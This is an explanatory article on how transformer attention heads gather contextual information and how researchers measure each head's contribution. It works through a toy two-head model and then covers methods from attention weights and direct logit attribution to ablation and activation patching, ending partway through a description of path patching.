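# How attention heads gather context into representations that later layers use for prediction

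## What does an attention head add to a token's representation?

A large language model produces text by predicting one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Almost all such models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of layers, each containing a number of attention heads. An attention head copies a weighted mix of information from earlier positions in the text into the current one. Heads matter because much of the information that helps a prediction lies outside the last token. After "Bonjour, Max:" the word "oui" is more likely than "yes", but the last token is a colon, which looks the same in French and English. In a transformer, only the attention heads can carry the evidence from "Bonjour" to the colon.

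Interpretability is the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs. Much of its vocabulary for attention heads comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which analyzes toy transformers with at most two layers.

### The residual stream

The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, with hundreds of entries in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer then computes updates from the current vectors and adds them to those vectors. The running total at each token position is that position's residual stream. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Components affect one another only by adding to the stream (writing) and taking their inputs from it (reading), and both operations multiply by a learned matrix. What a component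 writes stays in the total unless a later component writes its negative, and there are hints that a few heads and neurons do this.

A layer has two parts. In the first, several heads run side by side (12 per layer in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026)), and each adds its own output to the stream. The second part is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP). It multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, passes every entry of the result through a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the stream. The entries between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons. An MLP takes input only from its own position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes MLP layers as processing information within a position and attention layers as moving it between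 positions.

Attention heads move information only forward through the text, because a causal mask sets to zero any attention from a position to later ones. A head at position $i$ therefore draws only on positions $j \le i$. For example, the vector at the comma in "Bonjour, Max:" is the same whatever follows the comma, so what a head stores there cannot depend on the later positions that use it.

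After the last layer the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix $W_U$. This yields one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each by their total, which gives probabilities. Because the final stream is a sum, the logits split into one piece per component, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out:

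$$\text{logits} = W_U\, x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} W_U\, \text{out}_{\text{head}} + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} W_U\, \text{out}_{\text{MLP}}$$

The parts of this split are not entirely independent, because models rescale the stream before each component reads it, and again before the unembedding, by a factor that depends on the whole vector. Analysts commonly treat that factor as a constant.

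Elhage and colleagues also found that a transformer with no layers can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", because it maps the current token straight to logits. Adding MLPs without attention heads would not help it predict what follows "Bonjour, Max:", since the MLP at the colon receives only the colon's representation.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

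Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$ when it reaches the head. The head's output at position $i$ is

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share of the head's attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The computation has three steps. The matrix $W_V$ shrinks each source vector to a short value vector, often with 64 or 128 entries. The head then averages the value vectors using the attention weights. Finally $W_O$ expands the average to the size of the stream, and the head adds the result at position $i$.

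The weights come from two further matrices. $W_Q$ turns the vector at the current position into a query, $W_K$ turns the vector at each source position into a key, and the match between them is a dot product:

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

with $d$ the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax makes the weights at position $i$ positive and makes them sum to 1.

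An attention head has two separable parts. The query-key part ($W_Q$ and $W_K$) determines which tokens the head attends to, and the output-value part ($W_V$ and $W_O$) determines what it copies from them and in what form. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment. Suppose we run a model once, record all the attention weights, then run it again with those weights held fixed. In an attention-only model, the second run is a linear function of the tokens, because all the non-linearity is in computing the attention weights.

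Attention patterns are easy to plot, but a value vector is a dense list of numbers whose individual entries need not mean anything a person could name. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) starts from this contrast. Attention weights alone don't show how much a head adds, because the formula above multiplies each weight by a value vector. The weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to copy still has to put its attention somewhere. It often attends to a start token, a marker placed before the text, whose value vector for that head is so small that the head adds almost nothing despite the high weight. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that in Mistral-7B, an open model with 1,024 heads, about 60% of all attention goes to positions like this, mostly in the early layers.

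### Latent variables

A latent variable is a fact about the context that helps prediction but that the text doesn't have to state, such as the language of a passage, its sentiment, or the rule behind a list of worked examples. A latent representation is the pattern in the residual stream that carries such a fact. Researchers usually look for a direction in the residual stream. If the direction represents French, for example, a vector that lies further along it indicates French more strongly.

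Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that these patterns form because training pushes a model to distinguish two kinds of context whenever doing so lowers its prediction error. They also consider the sceptical reply that any system that predicts text well will end up with internal quantities that correlate with whatever produced the text, so correlation alone shows little. They draw on a stricter view, in which a pattern represents French only if the model's behaviour on French text depends on it.

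Experiments on Pythia, a family of small open models, meet that standard at least in part. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found single MLP neurons that are active on nearly all tokens of French text and on little else. Holding one such neuron at zero in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, raised the loss (the measure of prediction error) on French text by 8% and barely affected other languages. Doing the same to one neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised the loss by only 0.2%. The larger model has over forty times as many neurons, and presumably several of them encode the fact that the text is French.

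An example from computer code shows most clearly why attention heads are needed. The word "return" occurs in many programming languages, but one neuron activates on it only when the surrounding file is written in Go. The neuron is in an MLP, whose only input is the vector at "return". That vector must therefore already contain the information that the file is in Go, which only attention could have brought there.

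Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied how later layers use a German neuron in the 70-million-parameter model. The neuron separates German from English text with an F1 score of 0.97 (1 would be perfect), and replacing its activation with its average on English text raised the loss on German by more than 10%. The neuron affects the loss in two ways. It directly raises the logits of frequent German tokens, and it activates neurons in later layers that complete common German three-token sequences and stay inactive without it. In the second case, one component writes a fact about the context into the stream, and later components depend on it.

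### A model with two heads

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a toy model with two attention heads, no MLPs, and a residual stream with two coordinates. The first coordinate, $c$, records that the text is French. The second, $y$, is the logit of "oui" minus the logit of "yes" at the last token. The text is a start token followed by "Bonjour, Max:".

Early head E acts at the comma. It puts weight 0.8 on "Bonjour", which supplies 2 along $c$, and weight 0.2 on the start token, which supplies 0. It therefore writes

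$$0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 0 = 1.6$$

along $c$ at the comma. The comma, a token that belongs to no language, now carries the information that the text is French.

Later head R acts at the last token, the colon. It puts weight 0.5 on the comma and 0.5 on the start token, and its output-value part turns $c$ into $y$ with a gain of 1.5. So it adds

$$0.5 \times 1.5 \times 1.6 = 1.2$$

to $y$, and the start token again contributes nothing. If "oui" and "yes" were the only candidates and started level, a difference of 1.2 would make "oui" about 3.3 times as probable as "yes", or 77% against 23%.

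Head E is a gathering head, which means its output brings contextual cues together at a position that later components read from. Head R is a reading head, a later head that uses what a gathering head has stored to choose where to attend or what to copy. E adds nothing directly to $y$ anywhere, so a tally of each head's direct contributions to $y$ in a single run would show zero for E. But R has nothing to convert without E, so switching E off reduces R's contribution from 1.2 to 0.

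A head computes an average, so E's output depends on the proportion of French words among those it attends to, not on how many there are. Suppose the text before the comma held two French words, each supplying 2, and E split its 0.8 of attention evenly between them. It would still write 1.6. If one of the two were English and supplied 0, E would write 0.8.

The toy model is also simpler than a real one. In a trained model, no coordinate is labelled "French", so the researcher has to find the pattern, which is a direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. Dozens of heads and MLPs write to the same stream, and R could in principle have attended directly to "Bonjour" instead of the comma.

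### Three ways for one head to affect another

When an attention head writes to the residual stream, a later head can read the result through its queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these three cases Q-, K- and V-composition.

In the toy model, E affects R only through the values, since R's attention weights are given and E changes only what R copies from the comma. The two heads then behave like a single head, which the framework calls a virtual attention head. Its attention weight from the colon to "Bonjour" is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ and its gain is 1.5, so its contribution is $0.4 \times 1.5 \times 2 = 1.2$, as before.

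Composition through the keys changes where R attends. R gave the comma and the start token 0.5 each, so their attention scores were equal. Suppose R's key matrix also responded to $c$, so that E's output at the comma raised the comma's score by 1. The softmax would then give the comma $e/(e+1) \approx 0.73$ of the attention, and R would add about 1.75 to $y$ instead of 1.2. Composition through the queries would require an earlier head to write at the colon. If that head wrote "French" there, R's query could match French words anywhere earlier in the text. A virtual head cannot represent either case, because the earlier head changes the attention pattern itself.

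In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, the important links between heads ran through the keys. These links formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. Virtual heads had a small effect in that model, though the researchers speculate that they matter more in larger models.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of heads that resembles E and R in a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers gave the model sequences of random tokens in which the right successor of a token depended on which of several repeating chunks the token belonged to. The chunk is a latent variable because no token identifies it. A head in layer 14 attended to successors from the matching chunk. When the researchers switched off one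 head in layer 13, the layer-14 head still attended to successors but almost completely lost its preference for those from the right chunk, which shows that its attention pattern had depended on something the earlier head wrote.

Finding such links without an experiment for each pair of heads is harder. The original framework scores a link through the keys from the weights alone, as

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}} \rVert\, \lVert W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}} \rVert}$$

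where $W_{QK}=W_Q^{\top}W_K$, $W_{OV}=W_OW_V$, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is high when the earlier head writes along directions to which the later head is sensitive. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare the subspaces of the two heads instead, and report that this recovers the known links in a well-studied circuit more clearly. Both numbers describe what a later head could read. Whether it does so on a given text depends on the activations, and there Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend where it does.

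### Gathering early, reading late

Later layers cannot add information about the next token. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains that each layer computes its output only from the previous layer's vectors, so any information in the output was already in those vectors. "Bonjour" was in the input from the start, and the heads moved that evidence to the colon and turned it into a preference for "oui".

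The architecture also requires a reading head to be in a later layer than the gathering head it depends on, but this barely limits how deep in the model either head can be. The pair in Qwen2.5-1.5B is in adjacent layers, and a model could in principle have pairs like that throughout its depth.

Many researchers hold the stronger view, summarised in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), that early layers encode local and syntactic features, middle layers integrate context, and later layers refine the result for prediction. Studies of how models represent the language of a text only partly fit this pattern. In *Focusing on Language*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) scored every head in three multilingual models by how much the model's predictions in a given language depend on it, and found the high-scoring heads mostly in the lower layers. In one of the models, Aya-23-8B, switching off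 the top 2% of heads for Chinese raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 8.7 to 14.1, while switching off the same number of random heads raised it only to 8.9. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) finds that decoding into a particular language emerges in the later layers. But *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) locates the strongest language heads of Llama 3.1 8B in layers 12 to 20, and for languages with little training text in layers 28 to 31, close to the output.

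These results are hard to compare because a head can matter for French by collecting the evidence or by acting on it, and an importance score doesn't separate the two. The claim to examine is that heads in early and middle layers work like E, combining cues and storing the result, and that later layers work like R, turning what is stored into a prediction.

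## How can a head's contribution be read from a single run?

The least compute-intensive way to look for gathering heads and reading heads is to run a model once on a text, record the attention weights and vectors, and use them to compute a score for every head. Some scores measure which positions a head draws on and how much it copies from each, while others measure how its output affects the prediction. A gathering head can copy a lot from the context without directly influencing the prediction, so the choice of score partly determines which heads a researcher finds.

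### Attention weights

The simplest score is the attention weight $A_{ij}$, which every run already computes. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to study diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The paper ranks heads by their average distance to the tokens they attend to, weighted by attention. Zeroing the outputs of heads that attend to distant tokens impaired the use of distant context more than zeroing those of heads that attend to nearby tokens.

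Researchers also use attention weights to find retrieval heads, which copy information from far back in a long text. According to *DySCO* (2026), these heads concentrate attention on an earlier occurrence of the token the model is producing and typically make up less than 5% of all heads.

Attention weights carry some information about what a head does, but they leave out the value vectors and don't show what information an attended position holds. In the toy model of the previous section, for example, reading head R gives no attention to "Bonjour", even though everything it contributes comes from there. Attention weights also don't show why a head attends to a position, which requires tracing its attention scores to pairs of features at the attending and attended positions.

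### The length of what a head copies

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed bringing the value vectors back in. Their score is the norm (the length) of the vector that position $j$ supplies to the head's output at position $i$:

$$\lVert A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j \rVert$$

They tested it on BERT, an early Google model that predicts masked words from the context on both sides. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put very large weights on commas, periods and the marker that separates two passages, yet changing the weight on the separator hardly affected the model's predictions. The norms from 992 Wikipedia sequences explain why. These tokens generally supplied little, because a high weight tended to go with a short vector. The rank correlation between the weight and the length of the vector before weighting was −0.69 for the separator,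 compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

BERT's heads discount common words in the same way. Rarer words tend to supply longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while a word's attention weight has almost no relation to its frequency (0.06).

The norm measures how much information a head copies, but not what kind. A vector of length 1.6 gets the same score whether it points towards "French" or towards "oui". Norms can also overstate a position's contribution. If two positions supply long vectors in opposite directions, both get high scores, though the head's output is close to zero.

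ALTI, which Ferrando and others introduced in 2022, deals with cancellation by comparing each contribution with the total it helps to form. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) give the formula. For contributions $z_1, z_2, \dots$ to a vector $r$,

$$\text{proximity}(z_i, r) = \max\big(\lVert r \rVert_1 - \lVert z_i - r \rVert_1,\; 0\big), \qquad \text{share}_i = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_i, r)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, r)}$$

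where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Because the shares sum to 1, ALTI can combine layers: multiplying the tables of shares from successive layers estimates how much of each input token reaches a later vector.

ALTI does not account for a head's effect on the prediction. In the toy model, with coordinates $c$ for French and $y$ for "oui" over "yes", suppose one head writes $(4, 0)$ and another writes $(-1, 1)$. The total is $(3, 1)$, whose absolute values sum to 4. The first head's output is at distance 2 from the total and has proximity 2, while the second's is at distance 4 and has proximity 0. ALTI therefore gives the first head the whole share, although the second head supplied all of the preference for "oui".

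### Attended positions and input words

Combining layers matters because the vector at a position soon holds information from many other positions. Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, measured how far this goes in BERT. They used gradients, which give the change in a head's output $o$ per small change in some earlier vector $x_i$, and turned them into shares:

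$$C(x_i, o) = \frac{\lVert \partial o / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial o / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

When $x_i$ were the vectors entering the head, the correlation between these shares and the attention weights exceeded 0.85 in 90% of heads. When $x_i$ were the original input tokens, the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads after four layers, and the median correlation was below 0.25 in the last four of BERT's twelve layers.

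In BERT, the input words that shape a head's output are spread much more evenly on both sides of a token than the head's attention weights are. Early heads attend mostly to preceding tokens and late heads mostly to following ones. But the following positions already contain context from earlier words, so a late head that attends to them also collects information from those earlier words.

Pascual and colleagues also concluded that the separator stores general context, which later heads extract. This is compatible with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that heads get little from the separator, because the gradient shares sum to 1 even for a head that adds almost nothing. A head might take very little from the separator, and what it takes might come from the whole text.

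These results are now mainly of historical interest. BERT is small by current standards and has no causal mask, so the exact correlations don't carry over to models that generate text. The same cause is present in those models, though, because attention mixes positions in every transformer.

### Learning a coefficient for each head

Given such results, a plain average of attention over all heads and layers looks like a poor guide to which parts of a text a model used. For some models it is, and for others it works fairly well. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, replaced the plain average with a weighted one. Their method, AT2, scores a piece of text $s$ as

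$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{h} \theta_h\, A_h(s)$$

where $A_h(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to $s$ while the model writes its answer, and $\theta_h$ is a coefficient for that head.

To learn the coefficients, the researchers hid each token of a text from the model with probability one half and recorded the probability of the model's original answer. They did this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, then fitted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the visible tokens tracked that probability. Training therefore takes about 64,000 runs, but scoring a new text takes only the run that produces the answer.

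One example pairs a report of an American football game with a question about the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. In Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, a head in layer 19 attends to the three distances that the answer mentions. Two other heads attend to seemingly unrelated words, but a plain average gives them the same weight as the first.

On Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, AT2 predicted the effect of removing text better than plain averaging or gradients did, and it roughly matched a method that performs many new removals for each text. Coefficients learned from general instruction data worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. When questions came with several irrelevant passages, keeping only the passages that AT2 ranked highest improved the models' answers.

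Earlier studies cast doubt on using attention to explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace, for example, found in 2019 that attention weights can often change a good deal without much effect on the output. AT2's success suggests that some heads' attention is informative and that averaging over all heads obscures this information.

The coefficients do not measure what each head contributes. A head that attends to the right words but copies nothing useful from them could get a large $\theta_h$, because its attention predicts which words matter. AT2 would also fail on the toy model. No head attends from the colon to "Bonjour", so "Bonjour" scores zero whatever the coefficients are, even though removing it would remove the preference for "oui". AT2 does work on real models, even when the pieces of text are single tokens, which suggests that some heads usually attend directly to the relevant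 words while the model writes its answer.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution measures how far a head's output moves the logits without the help of any later component. It relies on the logits being a sum with one piece per component. For two candidate tokens $a$ and $b$, the score of a head is

$$(w_a - w_b) \cdot \text{out}_{\text{head}}$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two tokens, and $\text{out}_{\text{head}}$ is the head's output at the last position. A positive score means that the head favours $a$.

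In the toy model, the score is the $y$ entry of the output, so head R scores 1.2 and head E, which writes only along $c$, scores 0.

| | Gathering head E, at the comma | Reading head R, at the colon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weight on the word or comma it copies from | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Norm of what it copies from there | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Direct logit attribution, "oui" over "yes" | 0 | 1.2 |

Yet R's 1.2 depends entirely on E.

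E scores zero for two reasons. It writes at the comma, but the logits are a sum of only what components write at the colon. Even if E wrote at the colon, the information that the text is French wouldn't raise the logit of "oui" until a later component converted it into a prediction of that word. At least one of these reasons will apply to most gathering heads, because later components use what they write. Measures of direct effect therefore underestimate gathering heads and favour late layers, which have few components between them and the logits. A ranking topped by late heads doesn't show that early heads matter less.

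Direct logit attribution isn't an exact measure of the direct effect, because models rescale the final vector before the unembedding. Suppose the final vector is $(3, 4)$ in the coordinates $(c, y)$ and the model divides it by its length, 5, so the scaled $y$ is 0.8. Direct logit attribution gives 0 to a head that wrote only the 3 along $c$, because the head wrote nothing along $y$. But without that head the vector would be $(0, 4)$, its length would be 4, and the scaled $y$ would be 1. The head's true direct effect on the scaled $y$ is therefore $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$.

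Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in GPT-2 small. They compared the two quantities for every head on 1,000 text sequences and found an average discrepancy of 49% of the average true direct effect. They also trained versions of GPT-2 without the rescaling, which have slightly higher prediction error and a discrepancy of exactly zero. Removing the rescaling corrects the measure of direct effects, but a head like E would still score zero.

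### From heads to neurons

The same calculation works for targets other than the logits. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, took the inner product of a head's output with the input weights of an MLP neuron in the same layer or a later one:

$$\text{out}_{\text{head}} \cdot w^{\text{in}}_{\text{neuron}}$$

A large value means the head pushes the neuron towards activating. If the toy model had a neuron at the comma that read $c$ with weight 1, head E would score 1.6 for it. So this score can detect a gathering head that direct logit attribution misses.

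Neo and colleagues applied it to neurons in the last five layers of GPT-2 Large that promote one particular token. For each neuron, they took the 20 texts, out of 10,000, that activated it most strongly, and looked for heads that scored unusually high on some of these texts but not on others. One such head activates a neuron that promotes "as" after phrases like "as early" and "as high", but not after "such". A neuron that promotes "number" gets its input from one head in contexts about rankings ("debuted at number one") and from another in contexts like "mobile number" and "passport number".

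It is less clear how general this is. The researchers had GPT-4 describe when each head was active, then predict its activity on new texts from the description alone. The average accuracy was about 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. When they switched heads off, the token's probability fell more on texts where the head had been active, which supports the score, but the drops were small. The researchers suggest that other heads do the same job or take over when one is missing.

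A high score for one head doesn't guarantee that the neuron activates, because activation depends on the sum of everything written to the neuron's position. To find gathering heads with the score, a researcher also has to choose a neuron first. Neurons that promote a single token are mostly near the output, so starting from them leads to heads one step before the end of the computation.

### Combining share and direction

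ALTI measures how much of a vector a component accounts for, and direct logit attribution measures which prediction it favours. Bouger and colleagues multiply the two ideas together. Their influence score for head $h$ in layer $k$ is

$$S_{k,h} = \Delta_{k,h}\; C_{k,h}\; \alpha_k$$

where $\Delta_{k,h}$ is the head's direct logit attribution, $C_{k,h}$ is its share of the layer's attention output, and $\alpha_k$ is the layer's share among all layers.

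One test of the combined score, combining logit attribution and share, used a 12-layer classifier that labels prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to slip malicious instructions into a model's input. The highest-scoring heads were mostly in the last two layers. Switching off the six heads that scored highest on correctly detected attacks lowered the classifier's F1 score by 0.014, compared with 0.009 for six heads chosen by logit attribution alone and 0.007 for six chosen by share alone. When the heads were chosen on harmless prompts, logit attribution alone gave a larger drop (0.015) than the combined score (0.009).

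Such small differences on one classifier are weak evidence that the extra factors help. The formula also counts size more than once, because a larger output raises both $\Delta$ and the head's share. And because the score is a product, a head with no direct effect, such as E, would still score 0 however much it adds to the stream.

### LOCOS: direct effects split by source

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, divide direct logit attribution by the position that a head copies from. Their method, LOCOS, starts from

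$$\phi_j = w_{\text{answer}} \cdot \big(A_{tj}\, W_O W_V\, x_j\big)$$

which is what position $j$ contributes, through one head, to the logit of the correct answer at step $t$.

The aim was to find heads that the usual test for retrieval heads misses. That test requires a head's most attended token to match the token the model produces. It works when the answer appears word for word in the text, but a head can also attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki" if the text connects a person named Yuki with the tower. The experiments used NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides one relevant sentence in a text of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and asks a question that shares few or no words with that sentence.

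A head's LOCOS score is its contribution from the hidden sentence minus its contribution from an equally long average stretch of the remaining text, averaged over the steps that produce the answer. In the paper's illustration, a hidden sentence of 12 tokens contributes 4.7 through one head. The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, or 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the difference is about 4.5. The subtraction removes heads that favour the answer wherever they attend.

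To test the ranking, the researchers replaced the queries of the top heads with an average query, so that the current text no longer affected where those heads attended. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, disabling the top 50 heads this way lowered the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling the 50 heads ranked highest by the usual test lowered it to 0.292, and disabling random heads made little difference. The model could still do simple arithmetic and recall facts from training.

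The same 50 heads also mattered on two long-context tasks that were not used to choose them. On MuSiQue, where questions combine facts from several paragraphs, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08. On BABILong, where the model must follow an object through a long story, it fell from 0.62 to 0.20. Results for other models were less consistent. Across six models and both tasks, the LOCOS heads caused the largest drop in 6 of 12 cases. In the Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 models, heads chosen by the usual test caused a larger drop on MuSiQue.

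LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit, so disabling them could lower it wherever their contributions come from. Gema and colleagues therefore also disabled heads whose contributions to the answer were large but came mainly from outside the hidden sentence. Performance stayed near normal, so the source of the contribution matters as well as its size.

To test whether the heads' output directions were needed, they also kept the subtraction but replaced $\phi_j$ with the attention weight. Disabling the 50 heads chosen this way in Qwen3-8B left a score of 0.148, compared with 0.000 for LOCOS. In two of the six models, the two versions did about equally well. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention version found the more important heads, with a score of 0.118 after 20 heads were disabled, against 0.369 for LOCOS. Attention weights can evidently be a good guide when the comparison is well designed,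 though LOCOS was more reliable across models.

The top LOCOS heads in the Qwen3 models all lie in the last quarter of the layers. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly expected because LOCOS measures direct effect, and they made two checks. In Gemma-3-27B, they applied a learned correction for the difference between intermediate and final vectors. High scores stayed in layers 35 to 60 of 62, but two heads that LOCOS had missed appeared in layer 11. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, they used activation patching, which copies a head's activation from one run into another and so also captures indirect effects. The top ten heads were again mostly in the upper layers, but only two of them in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were also in the top ten for LOCOS.

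The late layers of these models therefore seem to contain many of the heads that bring the answer into the prediction. This does not show where the model computed the meaning of the hidden sentence, because LOCOS scores only what heads write at the positions where the model produces its answer. If an early head combined "Yuki" and "Eiffel Tower" within the hidden sentence so that a late head could find and copy the result, LOCOS would not count the early head's contribution.

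## How can a head's contribution be tested by changing the run?

A researcher can measure an early head's contribution by changing its output during a run and letting every later component compute from the result. If the prediction changes, it depended on what the head wrote, even if many components lie in between. These methods differ in what they replace the output with and in which later components they let the change affect.

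### Ablation

Ablation means replacing a component's output with a less informative one to see what the model loses. In zero ablation, the researcher runs the model on a text, runs it again with the head's output replaced by a vector of zeros, and compares the two predictions. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses this test on individual heads. In the toy model, zeroing either E's output of 1.6 or R's output lowers $y$, the preference for "oui" over "yes", from 1.2 to 0.

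Replacing a head's output with zeros can be misleading because the head may never output zeros on real text. Later components then receive a vector unlike any in training, and their response may have little to do with the head's normal role. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example from Pythia-160M, where the output of the last attention heads passes only through a rescaling before the unembedding. Zeroing one of these heads sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even when the head had been adding to that logit.

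Mean ablation instead replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference texts. This removes only what varies between those texts, so the result depends on the choice of texts. If half are French and half English, E's average output is 0.8, and the ablation lowers $y$ to 0.6. If all are French, the average is 1.6 and the ablation leaves $y$ unchanged, even though the preference for "oui" depends entirely on E.

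Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another text, drawn at random. In the toy model, using the output from an English text would worsen the prediction by 1.2, while using the output from another French text would not worsen it at all, so researchers average over several draws.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all three kinds on one scale. They take two texts that differ in a single fact and record a component's activation on each. If $m$ is the midpoint of the two activations and $\Delta$ is the other text's activation minus this text's, a replacement value $v$ has the dose

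$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the component's activation unchanged, 0 sets it midway between its values on the two texts, and −1 sets it to its value on the other text. E's output is 1.6 on the French text and 0 on the English one. When the model runs on the French text, zero ablation of E is therefore a dose of −1, mean ablation over a balanced set is a dose of 0, and mean ablation over French texts is a dose of +1. Ahmad and colleagues found that in real models, the same kind of ablation gave a different dose on every pair of texts. Two ablation scores are hard to compare unless their doses are similar.

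### Activation patching

In activation patching, the researcher chooses the text that supplies the replacement. They usually use two prompts that differ only in the fact of interest, such as "Bonjour, Max:" and "Hello, Max:". They run the model on one prompt and record the head's output, then run it on the other with the recorded output in place of the head's own.

Patching works in both directions. Putting E's English output into the French run lowers $y$ from 1.2 to 0, so the French prediction depends on E. Putting E's French output into the English run raises $y$ from 0 to 1.2, so that output is enough to produce the preference when everything else comes from the English prompt. As with resampling, the result varies with the donor prompt.

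Ablation and activation patching both measure a head's total effect, because all later components respond to the change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, borrow definitions from causal inference to separate this from the direct and indirect effects. Let $h$ be the head's normal output, $h'$ its replacement, and $m(h)$ the outputs of all later components when the head outputs $h$. Then

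$$\text{total} = y(h', m(h')) - y(h, m(h))$$
$$\text{direct} = y(h', m(h)) - y(h, m(h))$$
$$\text{indirect} = y(h, m(h')) - y(h, m(h))$$

Researchers measure a head's direct effect on the logits by changing the head's output while holding the outputs of later components fixed. To measure the indirect effect, they keep the head's normal output and give the later components the values they would have had after the change. The two effects add up to the total effect, apart from the effect of rescaling, because the logits are a sum of the components' contributions.

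| Change in $y$ when the head's output becomes zero | Gathering head E | Reading head R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total effect | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Direct effect | 0 | −1.2 |
| Indirect effect | −1.2 | 0 |

A head that gathers context for later layers should have a large total effect and a small direct effect. This combination doesn't prove that a head gathers context, because a head that only changes where later heads attend would also have it.

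### The average indirect effect

Causal mediation analysis treats the change of prompt as a cause, the prediction as its outcome, and the head as a mediator on the route between them. Vig and others used it in 2020 to study gender bias in language models. The researcher records a head's output on a clean prompt $x$, then runs a corrupted prompt $\tilde{x}$ that lacks the evidence for the right answer. Putting the recorded output into the corrupted run restores the evidence that passes through that head. The average indirect effect is the resulting gain, averaged over $N$ pairs of prompts:

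$$\text{AIE}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\,y\big(\tilde{x}_n \mid h := h(x_n)\big) - y(\tilde{x}_n)\Big]$$

Here $y$ may be a logit difference, as in the toy model, or the probability of the right answer. The calculation is activation patching averaged over prompts, and Rushing and Nanda treat activation patching and causal mediation analysis as two names for one technique.

In mediation analysis, unlike in the definitions above, "indirect" refers to the route from the prompt to the prediction through the head. The head may act on the logits directly or through other components, so the average indirect effect includes the head's total effect. For example, R has an average indirect effect of 1.2 because its French output raises $y$ from 0 to 1.2 in the English run. By McGrath and colleagues' definition, R's indirect effect is 0.

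Averaging also hides how a head's effect varies across prompts. A head that adds 1.2 on one prompt in four and nothing on the others gets the same score, 0.3, as a head that adds 0.3 on every prompt.

### Path patching

None of these tests shows that E affects the prediction through R. Path patching isolates one route, from a sender to a receiver. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops it into a general formalism. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of GPT-2 small, describes the procedure for attention heads:

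1. Run the original prompt and an alternative prompt, and record every head's output on both.
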